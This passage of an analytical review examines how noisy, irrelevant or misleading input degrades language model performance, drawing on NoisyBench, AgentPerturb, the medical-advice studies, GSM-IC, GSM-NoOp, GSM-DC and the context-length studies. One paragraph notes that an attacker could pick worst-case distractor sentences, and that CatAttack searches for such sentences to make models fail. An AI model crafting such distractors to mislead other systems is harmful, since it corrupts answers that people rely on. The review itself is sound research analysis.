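Clean scores predicted the overall ranking on NoisyBench fairly well. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between the clean averages and the hard-negative averages in the table, it is about 0.89. It is 0.86 for random documents and 0.96 for random conversations. (These correlations, like the others in this section that compare clean and noisy rankings, are calculated from the published tables.)

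Much of the correlation comes from the three smaller models, which scored well below the others on both clean and noisy input. The top four had clean averages within about seven points of one another. With hard negatives, gpt-oss-120b moved from third place to first, and the correlation within this group is only 0.4. Four models are too few for a stable estimate, but developers are most likely to need help choosing between models with similar clean scores.

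The ranking was also less stable on individual tasks. On MultihopRAG, the rank correlation between clean and hard-negative scores was about 0.45. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on that dataset from 84.0% to 33.0%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's only from 77.0% to 72.4%. On SealQA, another retrieval dataset, gpt-oss-120b lost more, dropping 22.8 points compared with 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging over eleven datasets hides these differences, which matter because most systems in use do one kind of task.

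Model size did not reliably predict performance on noisy input either. Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Noise generally lowered the larger models' scores less, with a clear improvement between 4 billion and 8 billion, but the 14-billion and 32-billion models had nearly identical results. Giving models tools raised their scores on clean input but lowered their scores on noisy input, so changing the software around a model could also reverse a comparison.

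### Results on models from 2026

Every model in NoisyBench dates from 2025. The main evidence on newer models comes from tests of agents. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Toolathlon requires an agent to carry out long tasks across several software applications.

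For each clean task, Xu and colleagues had a language model write twelve altered versions. An alteration could remove information, add irrelevant information or introduce an error. It could affect the user's request, the task procedures, the context from earlier interactions or the tool descriptions. Another model checked that every altered task still had a solution. For example, if the alteration removed something essential, the agent could recover it by asking the simulated user.

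Of the three types of alteration, only added irrelevant information is noise in the strict sense. For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, it did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while missing information did the most harm on Toolathlon, especially when it was missing from the user's request. The overall losses therefore include the effects of other defects as well as noise, particularly on Toolathlon.

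All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks. The next table compares these results with those from NoisyBench, with ranking and score level in separate columns.

| Test | Models | Rank correlation, clean and altered scores | Smallest and largest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyBench, random documents | 7 | 0.86 | 8% and 64% |
| NoisyBench, random chat | 7 | 0.96 | 16% and 29% |
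| NoisyBench, hard negatives | 7 | 0.89 | 30% and 81% |
| AgentPerturb, APEX-Agents | 10 | 0.65 | 3% and 47% |
| AgentPerturb, Toolathlon | 10 | 0.98 | 12% and 56% |

On Toolathlon, the models ranked in almost the same order on the altered tasks as on the clean ones. But it could not be predicted from the clean scores that Claude Opus 5 would keep most of its score (32.0 to 28.3) while GLM-5.2 would lose more than half of its already low score (16.0 to 7.1).

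The weaker correlation on APEX-Agents is mostly due to one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It had the highest clean score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on the altered tasks, which put it seventh. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.88. Each clean score comes from only 25 tasks, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but a fall of 41 points is too large to explain that way.

Kimi K3 had the smallest relative drop, losing 2.5% on APEX-Agents (from 40.0 to 39.0), but it was not a good choice either. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% and still scored 80.6 on the altered tasks, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

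Xu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between robustness and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader measure of ability that combines results from many tests. The three models with the highest index scores lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models, the overall relationship could have been due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53 on the index and lost 4% on APEX-Agents, while V4 Flash scored 52 and lost 47%. The models' ranking by loss on one benchmark was also almost unrelated to their ranking on the other. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should measure robustness in the setting where they intend to use a model.

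A score also doesn't measure how many tokens a model uses. Hunyuan-3-High, another of the ten, used 73% more tokens on average when it succeeded on altered tasks than when it succeeded on clean ones. The median hardly changed, so a small number of very long attempts caused the increase.

Other agent tests fit this pattern. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues found that noise from users and tools lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8%, and that the same noise affected some models much more than others. The average drop was 16.8% on search tasks and 24.1% on Vitabench, one of the benchmarks they used.

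*DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents a single document that supported a false answer. This is conflicting evidence, so the results are of little use for predicting the effect of irrelevant text, but they show how poorly a clean score can predict performance on misleading input. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 82.0% and 81.7% on clean tasks, but 1.0% and 15.7% with the misleading document. The ranking of two software frameworks for running agents also reversed: ReAct scored 81.7% on clean tasks and 15.7% with the misleading document, while MiroFlow scored 70.0% and 22.0%.

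### The case for trusting clean scores

The best evidence that clean scores do predict behaviour on noisy input comes from *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that once a question is easy for a model, it should stay easy however it is presented. On this view, robustness will improve as models do, and researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it separately.

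One study tested nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 100 examples from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging the tone of film reviews to graduate-level science. Every example appeared in 24 versions. Some versions changed the prompt's wording or worked examples, or added a random string to it. Others changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model counted as consistent on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Across models and datasets, performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the film reviews, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the examples.

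The two measures are bound to be somewhat connected, since a model that always answers correctly must always give the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues account for this by calculating how often 24 answers would agree if each were independently correct with a probability equal to the model's overall score. For the film reviews, the calculated agreement is 33% to 54%, well below the observed agreement.

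This comparison provides only limited evidence, because success on different versions of the same question is not independent. A model that always solves the same 90% of questions is consistent on at least 90% of them, while the calculation, which assumes independence, predicts about 8% (0.9^24). A model may therefore far exceed the prediction only because some questions are easier than others.

The 92.4% also comes from pooling very easy tasks with very hard ones. A developer usually wants to compare models on a particular task, where models with similar clean scores can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.

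Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that their findings concern light changes that preserve meaning and may not extend to other kinds. Results from NoisyBench suggest that they do not extend to all noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.0% on clean BBQ, which looks like mastery. Random documents lowered its score by only four points, much as the mastery argument would predict, but hard negatives lowered it by 33.5 points. Models with high clean scores seem reasonably robust to small changes in presentation, but much less robust to a long text that resembles the question.

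Rewording alone often lowers models' scores but leaves their rankings stable, according to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' summary of *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). That paper reports that only a small fraction of models kept the same accuracy after the questions were paraphrased, and very few improved. Scores would also drop on new wording if some of the original questions had leaked into training data, so sensitivity to wording may not explain the whole loss.

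### Messages from patients

Medicine is a useful test of the argument because models score highly on medical exams, mistakes can seriously harm patients, and patients' messages are not written like exam questions. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examined how the style and formatting of a patient's message affect a model's advice. It tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, all of which are much less capable than the models now in use.

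Their first experiment used 61 cancer cases with patients' questions, which GPT-4 had generated, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. They then altered each case in nine ways. Five were mechanical: typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, Llama-3-8B rewrote the text to sound uncertain, to sound more colourful and dramatic, to swap the patient's gender or to remove it.

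Llama-3-8B extracted three recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a test. Gourabathina and colleagues sampled each reply three times and subtracted the changes seen when the same model answered the same unaltered message again. The table shows the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

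| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

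The last column counts patients whom a model newly advised to stay at home although clinicians' answers indicated that they needed more care. Extra spaces also caused about 7% more errors for women than for men. But overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so other changes in advice must have offset the harmful ones.

Changes in tone are harder to classify as noise, because a patient who sounds unsure or alarmed may be giving a doctor real information, and a doctor might respond to it too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives both models and clinicians cases with altered gender, style and format, and examines whether their treatment choices change in the same way. Altering spaces and capital letters is clearly noise, and even that changed the advice by 5 to 6 points more than repeated sampling did.

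In a second experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues asked the models to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical licensing exams. The models received each case either as a complete description or through different kinds of conversation, with another AI system playing the patient. This time accuracy itself fell, by an average across seven changes of 7.5 points for the complete description and 7.6 for the full conversation. The researchers conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, but these two losses are too similar to support that. The losses were larger than in the first experiment because the cases and the task were different.

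### Separating noise from human interaction

In both experiments, software altered the messages and no real patient took part, so the alteration accounts for the whole gap in results between the original and altered messages. The gap therefore measures the effect of noise, not the effect of how people use a model. Real patients may leave out the decisive symptom, misunderstand the reply, or understand it and do something else, none of which is noise in the context window. Without the decisive symptom, the model is missing a premise and might give the wrong advice even if it were perfectly robust to noise.

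A study of real users therefore cannot attribute the whole difference between a model's exam score and people's eventual decisions to a lack of robustness. To separate the causes, researchers could take the same cases and compare the model's accuracy on the full written case, its accuracy with typing errors and irrelevant remarks added, its accuracy on messages people wrote themselves, and the decisions those people made after reading its replies. The difference between the first two would be due to noise. The difference between the second and third would combine noise with missing facts, and the difference between the third and fourth would show how well people understood and followed the advice. A model trained to ignore clutter could narrow the first gap, but it would also have to ask good questions to recover the missing facts.

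## Irrelevant facts and poor wording inside a problem

School arithmetic word problems are convenient for studying noise because they are a few sentences long and have one right answer, so an experimenter can add a single irrelevant fact and see whether the model's answer changes. Most of the tests below are based on GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 problems published in 2021 that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain their mistakes on slightly altered versions.

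### One useless sentence

Shi and colleagues built the GSM-IC test (2023) by adding one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. One possible addition is that Jeanne's neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

The irrelevant sentences came from templates with blanks for a person and a number. Shi and colleagues varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it named someone connected to a character ("Jeanne's neighbour") or a stranger ("Ada"), and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. The combinations produced 58,052 problems, and Shi and colleagues tested a random 4,000 of them, or about 40 versions of each original.

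| Model and prompting method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with one irrelevant sentence (%) | Originals solved in every version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6 |
| Codex, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18 |
| Codex, writing a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5 |
| Codex, chain of thought without a worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9 |
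| GPT-3.5, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 5 |

In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn.

The clean scores overstate the models' ability, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of these methods had already solved. On a wider sample of GSM8K, Codex scored 60.3% with the same chain-of-thought prompt. Some of the correct answers behind the 95% were probably so fragile that any edit, even a harmless one, could have made them wrong. But this selection effect cannot explain why the content of the added sentence mattered. Codex solved 80.7% of problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with an on-topic one. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when the sentence named someone connected to a character rather than a stranger, and about 4 points lower when its number was similar in size to those in the problem.

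Models sometimes went wrong without using the irrelevant number. In another problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months. The model must work out how much she will spend in a year, and the correct answer is $48. In the added sentence, her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model applied the 10 months to Maria's soap purchases and answered $960. With chain of thought, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, and the program it wrote multiplied $8 by 24 and printed 192. The last two calculations don't use the 10, so searching the working for the irrelevant number would miss some of the errors that appeared when the sentence was added.

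The failures were also concentrated in certain problems. Codex solved all 40 versions of six problems, but if it had had an independent 72.4% chance of solving each version, it would have solved all 40 for practically none.

The last column of the table also indicates what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who chose the worst sentence from GSM-IC's list could have made Codex, prompted with chain of thought, get 94 of the 100 problems wrong. CatAttack (2025) goes further by searching for irrelevant sentences that make models fail. Its results describe worst cases, so they are comparable with the last column, not with the average accuracy beside it.

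*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) built a later dataset by adding irrelevant quantities to word problems, and found an average relative drop in performance of about 26%. This is similar to the 24% relative drop on GSM-IC for Codex with chain of thought.

### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that models did well on GSM8K partly because its questions had leaked into their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

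Scores on the new versions were usually lower than on the originals, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemma2-9B-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. A new number changes the correct answer, so it is not noise in the sense used here, but the result became part of the debate over whether models reason.

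A second test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause to each template that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.) In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has.

Sunday's total is double 44, or 88, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The five small kiwis count towards the total, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted them and answered 185. Every other step in their working was correct.

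The next table gives the results for eight of the 25 models. The drops are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic (%) | GSM-NoOp (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 75% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 | 72% |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
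| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |

The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 65%". That figure appears to be the 65.7-percentage-point fall in Phi-3-mini's score from the full GSM8K test (83.7%) to GSM-NoOp, which is a relative drop of 78%. The abstract also reports significant drops across "all state-of-the-art models", but the strongest model tested, o1-preview, lost about 15 points.

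Not all of the published examples are as clear as the kiwi problem. In one, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291, and the question is what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is wrong because the prices given are current. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. A careful reader might do the same, since the donation is a condition in the question and has no other apparent purpose.

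### From wrong answers to "the model does not reason"

Mirzadeh and colleagues offered an explanation that attracted more attention than the scores. They hypothesised that models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". For GSM-NoOp, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The added clause does not change the right answer.
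2. A solver that worked out what the facts support would therefore give the same answer with the clause as without it.
3. Models get the answer wrong much more often when the clause is there.
4. So models do not work out what the facts support. They match the problem to patterns from training.

The models' errors give this some support. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models tended to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication, whatever the context. Difficulty is also a poor explanation for the mistakes of o1-preview, the strongest model. It scored 94.0% on problems with two relevant clauses added, but 77.4% on problems with one irrelevant clause added.

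They also argue that worked examples cannot fix this weakness, but their results are mixed. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, made little difference to some models but greatly improved some weaker ones.

#### Changed names and numbers

The statistical case for the drop on changed names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-evaluated 20 of the 25 models, all open and with no more than 27 billion parameters, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change between the 100 original questions and the 5,000 variants, and about one would be expected to do so by chance alone.

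The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the difference to be minor. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They argue that difficulty with large numbers, a weakness in arithmetic, should not count as a failure of reasoning. They then tried four other ways of writing the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of them. They conclude that only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, seem to rely purely on learnt patterns.

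The other models may still have been affected, because a real drop of a few points is difficult to detect with only 100 original questions. But these results make it unsafe to generalise about "language models" from the averages, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under an alternative test that other researchers proposed.

Długosz and colleagues re-evaluated only the effect of changed names and numbers, not irrelevant clauses, so their results are not evidence against the GSM-NoOp findings. The GSM-NoOp drops in the table above are too large for chance or bigger numbers to explain.

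#### Whether the clauses are really irrelevant

The best objection to GSM-NoOp is that some of its clauses may change the answer for a sensible reader, as the donated loaves might. Outsiders cannot count such clauses because Apple never released the data. Two groups have built their own versions, and their results support different conclusions.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and 945 of the clauses were usable. Accuracy on these problems fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The post concludes that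 models had reasonably guessed that the extra information was there for a purpose.

Some of the rejected clauses were clearly faulty. In one, reviewers had reclassified three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which would change his total. Others look like fair distractors. The audit rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month but accepted one that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, before the period in the question, although both are facts about the past that a careful solver would ignore.

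The filter may also remove the failures that the test was meant to find. If language models tend to leave small kiwis out of the count, an auditing model may label the clause ambiguous for the same reason that the tested models get the problem wrong. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, so the two often differed on which clauses were irrelevant. The loss on this larger set was still indistinguishable from zero. The models' actual distractibility therefore probably lies between the larger drop measured before filtering and the smaller one measured after it. 117 problems are too few to rule out a loss of three or four points, but enough to rule out one of 30.

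For *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible but irrelevant to the calculation. Qu and Gomes then checked a random sample by hand to confirm that the clause did not change the answer. The model they tested, Llama-3.3-70B from 2024, still made at least 720 errors in which its working used a number found only in the added clause, or roughly one for every seven problems with such a clause.

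They also wrote neutral filler clauses that matched the distractors in length and contained the same numbers. In 346 cases, Llama solved the problem with the filler but failed it with the distractor, so it was responding to what the clause appeared to mean, not just to the extra number or length. The 720 errors came from only 37 of the 100 templates, so some problems were much more error-prone than others, as in GSM-IC.

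Faulty clauses cannot fully explain GSM-NoOp's original scores, since a human-selected version still misled a fairly strong 2024 model. These results do not show that the newest models have the same weakness. The only evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 comes from clauses that language models both wrote and judged.

#### Whether a distracted solver can still reason

If falling for a clearly irrelevant clause showed that a model cannot reason, the same error would show that people cannot reason either. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies, published between 1979 and 2002, in which irrelevant information significantly lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults, yet few people would conclude that those children could not reason at all.

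It would help to know how often people would fail on these problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a school pupil with real mathematical understanding would not vary as the models do when only the names change, but they did not test any pupils. GPT-4o's score of 63.1% would look much worse if nearly all ten-year-olds answered 190 than if they also subtracted the small kiwis a third of the time.

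Telling the model that some facts may be irrelevant tests the earlier objection that readers reasonably expect a stated fact to matter. When Shi and colleagues did this, Codex, using chain of thought, regained only about 5 of the 23 points it had lost. This expectation may explain some of the errors on GSM-IC, but it seems unlikely to explain most of them, at least for a model of that age.

Other evidence suggests that models that fail these tests have much of the ability needed to pass them. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of the GSM-IC problems. *DIMSUM* (2025) gave models an outline of the facts in the kiwi problem, with the remark about small kiwis labelled as background. All the Llama models it tested then answered correctly, including the old and fairly weak Llama 2 13B. This is a single example, and the label removed the hardest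 part of the problem, but the result suggests that the models could do the rest. Qu and Gomes similarly trace Llama-3.3-70B's failures to one stage of its internal processing, where it chooses which operations to use, rather than to a general breakdown.

Whether these errors show that a model cannot reason therefore depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means always drawing the conclusion that the facts support, a single wrong answer shows that a person or a model does not reason. If it means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that mostly follow from the facts, the kiwi answer of 185 involves reasoning with one bad step. Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the models of 2022 to 2024 did not reliably separate the facts a problem needed from those it did not, so they were not logically consistent under noise. That is a serious fault in a system that people rely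 on, whether or not it also shows that the model was merely matching patterns.

### Counting the distractors

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add one clause at a time and score the final answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a test called GSM-DC in which they could choose the number of distractors and check each step of the working. A program creates every problem as follows:

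1. It draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another. The arrows never form a loop, so no quantity depends on itself.
2. It picks out a path through the graph that leads to the answer. The length of the path sets the number of reasoning steps.
3. It adds distractors, which are quantities off the path. A distractor may depend on quantities on the path, but nothing on the path depends on a distractor, so the answer cannot change.
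4. It turns the graph into sentences, shuffles the useful and useless ones together, and asks about the last quantity on the path.

A short problem from the paper can be paraphrased like this:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets.
- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets. (Distractor)
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets.
- The number of seafood supermarkets on Arts Campus equals its T&T supermarkets plus its meat markets plus Science Park's Zion Markets. (Distractor)
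- Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.
- How many meat markets does Arts Campus have?

Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 meat markets. GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5 to keep the numbers small, so the expected answer is 1, the remainder when 16 is divided by 5.

Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number. Path accuracy requires the working to include every necessary dependency and no extraneous quantities, even if the sums are wrong. Step accuracy, the strictest measure, also requires every calculation to be right. A model that wrote 4 × 4 = 2 would pass only on path accuracy. If it worked out the seafood supermarkets before giving the correct answer of 1, it would pass only on answer accuracy.

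One study tested six models with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each condition. On five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 cut step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1, both from 2025.

Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, so these large falls do not mean that users would have received wrong answers 81% or 98% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the relatively high answer accuracy to the fixed format of the solutions, which the models had learnt from examples in the prompt. Luck may also have helped, because there are only five possible answers modulo 5 and a blind guess is right one time in five. The problems behind the starting figures of 43% and 26% already contained a distractor, so those figures do not show accuracy on clean problems. They are far below the scores that such models reach on ordinary school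 problems, which suggests that the unusual format and the all-or-nothing scoring were difficult in themselves.

#### The claimed power law

Yang and colleagues also report that errors grow with the number of distractors, *m*, roughly according to a power law:

error rate = *c* × *m*^δ

Here *c* is the error rate with one distractor, and the exponent δ measures how quickly errors increase as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, and conclude that irrelevant material does more harm when the reasoning is longer.

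The figure of 0.49 does not fit the accuracies they report. With five steps, Grok's error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15. The exponent that links these two points is

δ = ln(81/57) / ln(15) ≈ 0.13.

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 74% to 98%, which gives an exponent of about 0.10. With an exponent of 0.49, Grok's error rate would have started at 57%, passed 100% at the fourth distractor, and reached 215% by the fifteenth.

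Random variation cannot account for a gap of this size. A curve fitted to all the points need not pass exactly through the first and last, but it could not come near 215% and still describe the data. The fit may be to some other quantity, or to only part of the range. Any power law for an error rate must also stop holding eventually, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

The finding that more distractors cause more errors does not depend on the formula. The claim that the damage grows faster in longer problems has weaker support, because the exponent for five-step problems (0.13) is close to the one reported for two-step problems (0.11). Grok lost 24 points on the five-step problems, but judging whether that is unusually steep would require comparing that drop with the one on shorter problems.

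### Messy wording

The added clauses in these tests are all grammatical and easy to read, but real users also leave sentences unfinished, put facts in a confusing order and mention things unrelated to their question. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) systematically alters school arithmetic problems to imitate this variation. It focuses on complex, ill-formed or noisy input, where a model has to leave out irrelevant details and reorganise the important points before it can solve the problem.

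One study found that noise could impair the reasoning of open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, while closed models were more robust. The same gap appears in GSM-NoOp, where the open models in the table above kept 22% to 34% of their GSM-Symbolic score and the four closed models from OpenAI kept 59% to 83%.

The gap between open and closed models on GSM-NoOp could easily reflect size and training, since the open models in the table have at most 27 billion parameters and started from lower scores. Openness itself cannot be the cause, because publishing a model's parameters does not change how it processes a prompt. Irrelevant facts also affect closed models, as GPT-4.1's results on GSM-DC show.

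A low score on messy problems may partly reflect missing answers, as with some of the losses on NoisyBench. When Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply, and many of its answers were empty. The new examples were clearly written and the problems had not changed, so the model seems to have had trouble with the unfamiliar format rather than the facts.

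## The effect of sheer length

Adding distractors to a problem, as NoisyBench does, also makes the input longer. A model could then fail for any of three reasons. It may not find the passage it needs, it may find that passage but follow a similar, misleading one, or the extra length may make it worse at the task, whatever the added text contains. Developers need to know which reason applies because removing misleading passages would help with the second problem but do little for the third unless it also made the input much shorter.

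| Possible cause | What the experimenter varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the passage | Where the passage sits, or whether the model has to copy it out or use it | The passage and the surrounding text |
| Competition from similar content | Whether the filler resembles the evidence | The length of the input and the position of the evidence |
| Length itself | How much empty filler there is | The evidence and its distance from the question |

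Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran the second kind of experiment on five open models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to find a fact in a long input. With neutral filler, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, and for one model this held up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The competing statements therefore caused nearly all of the drop in these models' ability to find a fact. Length might still affect how a model uses a fact once it has found it.

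### The perfect-retrieval experiments

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out the first cause. ("Retrieval" here means locating text that is already in the context window, not fetching documents from outside.) They took short problems, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. There were four tasks:

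- **VarSum:** the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- **GSM8K:** the evidence is a school arithmetic problem with worked steps, and the question asks for the result.
- **MMLU:** the evidence is the description in an exam problem, and the question gives four options.
- **HumanEval:** the evidence describes a short program, and the question asks the model to write it.

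The researchers put the evidence in one block at the start of the input to make it as easy to find as possible. Earlier research had found this position to be among the easiest. The first filler was a collection of essays by Paul Graham, who writes about technology and start-ups.

To check retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. A copy that differed at all from the original scored zero. The next table shows the results for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler.

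| Model | Task | Copied exactly (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | VarSum | 100.0 → 83.0 | 96.0 → 11.0 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 99.1 → 89.0 | 87.8 → 75.5 |
| Llama | MMLU | 97.0 → 97.0 | 63.2 → 39.0 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 100.0 → 89.2 | 57.3 → 9.7 |
| Mistral | VarSum | 100.0 → 99.0 | 68.0 → 2.0 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 95.3 → 84.6 | 70.6 → 36.4 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 97.4 → 68.5 | 54.1 → 33.8 |
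| Mistral | HumanEval | 81.5 → 91.0 | 34.8 → 0.0 |

Retrieval was imperfect in some rows. Mistral's copying got much worse on MMLU, and Llama's copying fell nearly as much as its solving on GSM8K. The best evidence for an effect of length itself comes from Llama on MMLU and Mistral on VarSum, where copying hardly changed but the models solved far fewer problems. Much of the loss also appeared at relatively short lengths. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama had already lost 59 points on VarSum, although its developer claims a window of 128,000 tokens.

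The paper's abstract gives the losses as 13.9% to 85%. The 85% is Llama's fall on VarSum in percentage points. The 13.9% may instead be a share of the clean score, since the smallest loss at 30,000 tokens is 12.3 points, or about 14% of that score. In consistent units, the range would be 12.3 to 85 points, or 14% to 100% of the clean score. The abstract also refers to five models, but Du and colleagues ran the copying test and the test with essays on only these two. They explain that the three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

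Because the copying took place in a separate run, it shows that a model could find the evidence when asked to copy it, but not that it did so while solving the problem. *RecaLLM* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it did. It tested whether models could look up an entry in a long list before and after working on a mathematics problem. They were much less accurate at the lookup afterwards, even though their mathematics remained good. Even when the experimenters supplied the right key and the exact words leading up to the value, the models often made up the value.

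In an example from Du and colleagues, the model found a fact but then failed to use it, which is harder to explain as a failure to find information. The problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100. Three steps later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

### Whether the filler was neutral

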